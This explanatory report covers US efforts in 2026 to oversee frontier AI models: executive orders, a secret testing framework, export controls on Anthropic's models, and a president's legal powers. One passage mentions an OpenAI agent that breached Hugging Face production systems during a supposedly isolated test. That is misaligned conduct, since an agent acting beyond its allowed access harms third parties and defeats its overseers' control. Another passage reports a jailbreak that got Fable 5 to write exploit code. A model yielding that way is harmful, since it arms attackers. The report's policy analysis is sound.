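# A US Standards Body for AI Models: Executive Orders, Legal Powers and the Record of Similar Institutions

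## What a standards body does, and how the US debate began

A standards body is an organisation that writes agreed technical requirements and, in some cases, tests products or certifies firms against them. Americans rely on such bodies for electrical wiring, stockbroking and the power grid. None yet has legal authority over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any time. Two presidential documents from 2026 have raised the question of whether one should. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which allows AI developers to volunteer their models for government tests of cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. A second order, still only a draft, would create an industry-run body to set and enforce standards for AI models.

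### Standards and regulations

A technical standard is a written specification, such as how thick a wire must be for a given current or how a laboratory should measure the strength of concrete. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, compliance with a standard is voluntary, while compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory. The boundary between the two can be unclear, and *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, traces regulatory uncertainty to the agreement's loose definition of "standard".

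In the United States, private non-profit organisations usually write standards, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Examples include the National Fire Protection Association and the engineers' association IEEE. Federal law pushes agencies towards these private standards. As Standards Portal, a reference site on the US system, explains, Congress told NIST to steer federal, state and local government towards voluntary standards and away from those that agencies write in-house.

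The National Electrical Code, published by the National Fire Protection Association, shows how a voluntary standard can become binding. The association cannot fine anyone for bad wiring. But a shop owner can put the code into a contract, and an electrician who ignores it is then in breach. A government department can do the same when it commissions an office, so any builder who wants the work has to comply. A law or regulation can also cite the code. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, incorporated it into its regulations by reference, according to Standards Portal. From then on, an employer with dangerous wiring was breaking federal rules, even though the code itself had not changed. A drawback for any fast-moving technology is that a federal rule cites one particular edition, which stays binding until the agency amends the rule, even if the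 private body has since revised its standard.

### The five working parts

Any scheme of this kind for AI models has to settle five matters, whoever runs it:

- Which models it covers. The line can follow the computing power that went into training, the model's measured abilities or the size of the company. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would begin with models whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and concedes that this measures scale and not capability.
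- What it requires of them. A requirement might be that the model refuses to help break into a hospital's network, or that the developer guards the model's files against theft.
- How someone tests them. Much of the argument in 2026 has concerned pre-deployment testing, in which an outside party examines a model before the developer releases it.
- Who checks compliance. This could be the developer itself, an auditor it pays, a private body or a government agency.
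- What follows a failure. The range runs from a repeat test to a fine to a ban on release.

Conformity assessment is the testing, auditing or certifying that shows whether a product or firm meets a standard. The current American proposals are weak on this. Thomas finds rough agreement among them that some body should set standards for models to meet before release, but almost nothing on who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that contested or defied a finding.

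### Who does what in Washington

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies, but it binds private companies only as far as a statute or the Constitution already gives the president power over them.

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, researches measurement and helps industry develop voluntary standards, but it does not regulate. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and runs unclassified tests of what their models can do in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. NIST reports that CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing arm, to help evaluate AI systems that agencies buy. The Biden administration founded the center as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary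 Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. It kept that name throughout the spring and summer of 2026. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the center's NIST web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

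The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, its director sets the level of cyber capability that makes a model a "covered frontier model". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power, water and other essential systems defend their networks. The Treasury manages federal finances and works to keep the financial system stable, and the June order put it in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the securities markets and supervises FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers.

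### Claude Mythos Preview and the drug-approval comparison

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model was skilled at hacking, the company did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

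Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix their systems before attackers had comparable tools. By early June these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. In its April announcement, Anthropic also suggested an "independent, third-party body" of private and public organisations, intended to host this repair work rather than to approve models.

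Until then, the White House had taken a hands-off approach to AI. On his first day in office, Trump had rescinded a Biden-era requirement that companies submit safety test results to the government. Attitudes changed quickly after Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives about the model, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By early May, officials were considering a working group of executives and officials to study reviews of new models before release, Quartz reported, citing the New York Times.

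On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, went further on Fox Business. He wanted a process by which models that might create vulnerabilities would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence and approved it, so the burden of proof is on the company, which cannot sell the drug if the agency does not respond. The obvious candidate to review AI models was CAISI, which had completed 40 evaluations. It already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that same week it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had about 30 staff. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, put CAISI's total funding since 2024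 at $30 million and described it as "chronically underfunded".

The idea was dropped within the month, after technology companies and other parts of the White House objected. On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an order hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China (Fortune, 2026). The order he signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government voluntary access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, compared with 90 days in a leaked draft. CSIS judged that the order might change little in practice, since the main developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. Tech Policy Press, an online publication, objected that a classified NSA evaluation before a model's commercial launch does not amount to passing a safety review, because the public learns nothing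 about what the model can do.

### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the signing, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, while Fable 5, the same underlying model with much heavier safeguards, went on general sale. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter imposing export controls, which limit foreign access to sensitive technology. The controls barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

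Most of what is known about the cause comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the matter in its own favour. The government did not publish the letter, which gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on older and weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities and all of them could write the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic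 also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

It still trained an extra filter, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after it had become unavailable.

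The Commerce Department has often sent private letters of this type to makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published while the ban was in force, said that applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. It also noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The government had published no reasons for the ban, so outsiders could not rule this out.

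### The request to OpenAI

While the controls on Anthropic were still in place, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that the government now treated models of that calibre this way.

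The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 partners. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it sent names to officials, who gave feedback. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the most serious category of cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack unaided. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default".

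CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a green light, and OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who rejected the source's description: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that the June order bars mandatory licensing and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

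### The complaint that the government was improvising

That denial is hard to reconcile with a launch in which officials had vetted each customer. It also strengthened the critics' argument, because a company cannot appeal when it is refused a permission that officially does not exist. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the country had had an informal licensing system since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Roytburg and Nolan also report a worry that officials working without published criteria could favour one company over another.

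Measured against the five working parts, both episodes had heavy consequences and came to include serious testing by CAISI. But neither company could have looked up beforehand whether a rule covered its model or what it had to demonstrate before release. Anthropic conceded that developers also had no common way to rate how bad a jailbreak is, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little work it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

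Both companies had lost sales to the restrictions, so they had a financial interest in complaining, but neither asked to be exempt from government oversight. OpenAI wanted a repeatable process for future releases. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models under a statute with a transparent and fair procedure, and said the June directive met none of those conditions.

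Proposals for a more regular system followed within weeks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal rules in June, and Google based its framework on the structure of FINRA. In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, to be running before the end of the year. Days later, as Thomas recounts, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator of frontier AI that would answer to the SEC, and that the plan was with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, for review.

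## What the 2026 executive orders and drafts say

Bessent's plan was one of several measures that reached different stages. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, and in August officials finished a testing framework under that order but did not publish the framework. Another order, which would create a self-regulatory body, is still a draft. In September the president and six companies signed a voluntary accord, which adds no legal requirements.

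### Executive Order 14409

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals first with defending computer systems and then with frontier models.

Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, whose participation is voluntary. Models like Claude Mythos Preview find many software flaws, and without coordination several organisations may scan the same code and report the same bug. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm that the flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. It has no role in evaluating the models that find the flaws.

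CSIS linked the choice of the Treasury to worries about the financial sector and to Bessent's own contacts with developers. But most of the government's cyber expertise is in other offices, which the order gives only a consulting role. Another weakness is that the order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The Next Web reported that the White House also launched Gold Eagle over the summer to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence. Its purpose overlaps with the clearinghouse's, but it is unclear whether the two are the same programme.

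Section 3(a), on the models themselves, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests that score models' cyber capability. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. Agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn its model's score or the threshold.

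Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that this part of the scheme is not voluntary. The NSA can label a model whether or not the developer takes part, using a test that the developer cannot see or contest. The text itself imposes no duty on anyone as a result of the label, but the label could still matter commercially, since customers and other agencies may treat a model differently once the NSA has judged it dangerous.

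The steps in section 3(b) are voluntary for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protection for trade secrets. It can also work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a window before public release. If a developer followed the path Anthropic took with Mythos Preview, the government's 30 days would come before the first bank or software company received the model. The public launch could come much later or never. The order does not specify what happens after a bad result. If testers found on the twentieth day that a model could break into a power company's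 network, they could warn the developer, but the order gives them no power to delay the release.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic ten days after the signing. A White House official could therefore truthfully say in July that the order bars mandatory licensing, even though other officials had just been vetting OpenAI's customers one by one.

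The order gives no role to CAISI, the government's most experienced tester of frontier models. It mentions the Commerce Department only as a body to consult, through the director of NIST. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the security firm HackerOne, told Axios that people would ask whether the center's role was "being reduced or simply redefined". Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) also cited a source who said that officials had made CAISI take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House was working on the order. Later in June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings.

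### The draft abandoned on 21 May

The order that Trump declined to sign in May was almost the same as the signed order. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed a leaked copy, which contains the clearinghouse, the classified benchmark, the NSA's designation power and the ban on reading the section as a licensing requirement. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences. The draft allowed up to 90 days of access instead of 30, and it had agencies consult the director of NIST directly rather than through the Secretary of Commerce. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days. The day before the planned ceremony, sources describing the draft to Axios spoke of "at least" 90 days before public release, which would have been much stricter than the leaked wording.

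David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, reportedly took the industry's objections to Trump the night before. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory. He reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted" (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders wanted more oversight and had urged the president to sign. Politico instead attributed the cancellation to the top chief executives being unable to attend.

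Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry but thought Sacks had "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same text twelve days later. The summer's events suggest that the cut to 30 days may not have hurt cyber testing much. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted 13, and CAISI tested during both. But these are only two cases, and both concerned hacking, which may be quicker to measure than other dangers because a tester can often see within hours whether an attack works.

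### The unpublished testing framework

The voluntary framework that section 3(b) called for was due on 1 August. A White House official said on 3 August that it was complete, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. The framework was not classified, but the official told Axios that this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

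The next day, White House staff took companies through the document. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended. Forlini's sources called the document a draft, and the participants discussed holding another event, so the text may have changed since. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

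Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The order, by contrast, mentions only cyber capability and makes no exception for open models. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The classified threshold may be more precise, but only companies that officials decide to tell will know it.

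During the 30-day review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single office in charge. The framework also limits employees' access to the model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit would be a real constraint, because AI companies use their unreleased models in their daily work.

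Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible, which makes the test results more relevant to the product customers will use. But this timing leaves out the months of internal training and testing, when some of the year's worst incidents happened. In July, during what was supposed to be an isolated test, an OpenAI agent breached part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unreleased model was partly responsible. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* argues more broadly that the leaked contents seem to miss many of the core concerns about AI safety.

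The framework's exclusion of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, drew the most argument. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Developers cannot recall copies of an open model, so testing before release matters more for these models than for closed ones, which their owners can patch or switch off. On the same day as the White House briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the Black Hat security conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's first choice. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) observed that this left unresolved how officials would assess the risks of the technology they were promoting.

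Many of the best open models are Chinese, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer argued that a cooperation scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for them, because a Chinese developer has no reason to hand its model to the NSA. The government has other options, such as trade restrictions on Chinese developers, and officials had considered several. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, expected the exclusion of open models from the review to help Chinese open-source companies, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). American companies with open models were divided. Their models are exempt from the review, but some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models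 that appear to have government approval.

It is uncertain whether anyone was using the framework by the end of August. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was in extensive talks with developers, but he named none that had submitted an unreleased system. His remark also points to a conflict of interest, because the NSA both decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered and is an eager user of them. A developer that submits a model for testing may be showing it to a future customer. A national security memorandum of 5 June told agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites reporting that the NSA was already trying out Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in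 those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

By early September, federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy was among the framework's critics.

### The draft order for a self-regulatory organisation

While one group of officials was writing the framework, another was working on a more permanent arrangement. Bessent's plan was for a new regulator that would vet the safety of AI models with help from industry. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, says Bloomberg reported the plan on 17 July, three days after Hassabis published his proposal.

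Sources told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms, which wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies, which wanted an end to improvised interventions like those in June. Both groups would have a larger role in setting safety standards. The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that rivalled more expensive American ones and set off a fall in AI-related shares, added urgency. Sacks drew the opposite lesson from the model and blamed America for "tying itself in knots" with ideas such as government approval of AI.

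Trump had not reviewed the plan, and its most important details were undecided. Bloomberg could not establish what tests the body would run, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. A role for the SEC is awkward because it regulates securities markets, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public, though both were considering it.

Over the following weeks the idea became a draft executive order. It called for a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The members would be the companies that produce state-of-the-art models. Two people who had seen a draft described it to The Information for *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, whose headline indicates that work on the order had stalled by late August. *US still pinning down AI approach*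 (Hess, 2026) also said on 28 August that progress had reportedly stalled, and described the proposed body as a public-private organisation to supervise the release of models. The White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, over the protests of Nvidia and other technology companies.

Support for the idea continued after the stall. On 3 September, the Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that frontier AI changes too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking and that an industry body might be the best option. A year earlier, the same newspaper had published a piece arguing that such bodies should be abolished because they wield government powers without being accountable for them.

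### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which had attended the August briefing, was not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

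- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), in training as well as in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
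- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these and makes sure that repairs happen.

The accord reaches further into the companies than the August framework because it applies during training. It is also the only 2026 measure that specifies who checks compliance. But the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, and reports to that company's own board. A developer could have excellent controls for a model that is too dangerous to release, and the four layers include no common limit that would show this. The companies have not yet written shared standards, but they promised to meet regularly to do so.

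Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and said it was morally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirement, and Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, pointed out that enforcement was the obvious question from the start. The document allows that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

Trump also told reporters that day that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not say who might serve on it or what powers it would have. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) relates the signing to the midterm elections. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

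On the day of the accord, Trump also signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), the order that changed the government's term for AI. Anyone looking for later federal policy has to search for both "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence".

The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its purpose is to coordinate US policy on AI, according to Open Magazine. A coordinator could speed up decisions that had been moving between the Treasury, the NSA, Commerce and several White House offices, but coordination alone does not determine which models a rule covers or what it requires of them.

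### The gaps in each measure

The table compares the main measures with the five working parts. The entries for the August framework come from leaks, and those for the SRO come from press reports.

| Measure and status | Models covered | What it requires of them | Tests | Who checks compliance | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May draft (abandoned 21 May) | Those above a secret cyber threshold | Nothing | Classified benchmark, up to 90 days' access | No one | Nothing |
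| Executive Order 14409 (signed 2 June) | Those above a secret cyber threshold | Nothing | Classified benchmark, up to 30 days' access | No one | Nothing |
| August framework (finished, unpublished) | Closed, state-of-the-art, a national security risk; terms undefined | Secure storage and access logs during review | Review by officials from several agencies | Unknown | Unknown |
| SRO order (drafted, reported stalled in late August) | Those of companies with state-of-the-art models | Standards that industry would help set | Undecided in July | Unknown | Unknown |
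| White House Accord (signed 29 September, voluntary) | Frontier models | Internal controls; shared standards to follow | Developer's own monitoring | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Nothing in law |

The May draft and the signed order are strongest on testing, but neither contains a standard in the usual sense, such as the minimum beam strength in a building code. The NSA's threshold marks the point at which the government takes an interest in a model, and a model that crosses it has not failed a test. The order does not define what makes a model acceptable, so a developer that wanted to comply in advance would have no requirement to meet.

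The last column is the emptiest. The heavy consequences of 2026, the export controls on Anthropic and the vetting of OpenAI's customers, did not come from any of these documents. The government showed that it could stop a release, but it did not specify in its later measures when it would do so again.

### The argument over a voluntary system

At Black Hat, Cairncross gave the fullest defence of the administration's approach. He said that regulation would strangle the industry and that any rules would be "obsolete 48 hours after" they were adopted. He wanted a flexible structure in which companies and officials exchange information and respond quickly. BGR called the voluntary framework a workable starting point. There is evidence that companies cooperate without a legal duty. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, when the framework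 did not yet exist.

That cooperation is hard to interpret. Google acted a few weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's newest models off the market. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and a company that volunteers for that reason may be doing so under threat of something worse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

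Other critics want firmer rules. The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary system has gaps if a major developer stays out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the danger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy non-profit, said a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants oversight to move to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

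Secrecy is easier to justify for the NSA's hacking tests than for other parts of the system. If the NSA published the tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn something from the tasks. These reasons do not apply to the definition of a covered model, the rules for handling a developer's files or the way officials choose trusted partners. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and the White House official who defended keeping the framework private did not claim that it was secret.

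Cairncross's point about speed is a stronger argument against a detailed statute than against rules in general. Agencies produced the August framework in 60 days and could revise it as quickly, whether or not it was public. But a faster process would not reassure every developer. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios in June that policy had become less predictable because the administration was willing to change its approach whenever the president's views shifted.

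## What a president can order without Congress

A president could not make testing compulsory just by signing a stricter version of Executive Order 14409, because an order binds private companies only where a statute or the Constitution supports it. No federal law requires AI developers to submit their models for testing, so a president would have to rely on laws Congress wrote for other purposes, such as government purchasing, exports and military supply.

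To see how far those laws extend, suppose a company has trained a model that can write working exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a computer). The NSA wants to test the model before release, and the company refuses.

### The steel seizure case

The leading case on presidential orders is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, because the army needed steel for weapons. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself".

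Congress had already passed laws that let the government seize property in an emergency, including the Defense Production Act of 1950. The government had not followed that Act's procedure, and told the Court that the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised the action and weakest when the president was defying Congress. Where Congress has been silent, the outcome depends on the circumstances. A direct order to hand over the AI model would probably fall into this middle category, since Congress has neither required such tests nor forbidden them. Truman's position was worse in one respect, because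 Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power when it rewrote labour law in 1947. But he lost despite a war and a threatened steel shortage, so the company would have good reason to challenge the order in court.

### Purchasing conditions

The government has more freedom as a customer. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the president set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency. In 1979 a federal appeals court upheld an order from President Jimmy Carter that denied large contracts to companies that ignored wage and price guidelines. The court accepted that holding down prices could save the government money. In 2021 President Joe Biden required contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Several appeals courts blocked that order in parts of the country because they did not think a law about efficient purchasing could support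 so broad a public health measure.

Trump has already used this power for AI. In July 2025 he told agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A similar order could limit purchases to models that CAISI had tested. It would probably be easier to defend than the vaccination rule, because the test would examine the product the agency was buying. Thomas suggests going further and making federal contracts conditional on standards that an industry body writes and CAISI approves.

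The conditions are looser for now. According to the Congressional Research Service, the national security memorandum of 5 June says AI systems adopted by defence and intelligence agencies should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These qualities could become a purchasing standard, but someone would have to decide how to measure them.

If the company still refused, it would lose its federal customers but could go on selling to banks, hospitals and the public. That might hurt a developer with large defence contracts, but not one that earns nearly all its money elsewhere. The government would also lose the use of the model.

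### CISA directives to civilian agencies

Executive Order 14409 told CISA to issue "Binding Operational Directives" by 2 July. These directives bind federal civilian agencies, not companies, and cover the security of the agencies' own systems. CISA's power to issue them comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which leaves out military and intelligence systems. The June order deals with those systems separately, through the Defense Department and a committee on national security systems, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) explains.

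In an early directive under this power, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies in September 2017 to find and remove software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The department was worried about the company's links to Russian intelligence. Agencies had 90 days to start removing the software. American households and businesses could keep using it, and the Commerce Department did not ban new sales to them until seven years later, under a different power that covers technology from foreign adversaries.

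CISA could treat the AI company the same way and order civilian agencies to stop using its products. It could also order them to fix the flaws the model is likely to exploit. A 2021 directive already gives agencies two weeks to repair most newly listed flaws that attackers are using. These measures would protect agencies from the model's effects, but CISA still could not obtain the model. State governments and the private owners of power and water systems could accept CISA's help but would not have to obey its directives.

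### Export controls

The controls on Claude Fable 5 in June showed that export law can shut down a model within hours. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict sales of dual-use technologies such as sensors and lasers, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service sees Executive Order 14409 as treating advanced AI similarly. Commerce can write a general rule or send a single company a letter saying it now needs a licence. The regulations also count giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a letter about exports could apply to Anthropic's own employees.

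In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department had issued a general rule requiring licences to export the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. Companies could read the rule's threshold in advance, unlike the reasons for the letter to Anthropic. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

A letter would be the quickest way to put pressure on the company in the example. If the company could not tell foreign users from American ones, it would have to switch the model off for everyone, and officials could offer to lift the controls in return for a test. But export law covers only foreign access, so a company that checked its customers' nationality could keep selling to Americans and let its American staff use the model internally. As developers build such checks, letters would become somewhat less effective.

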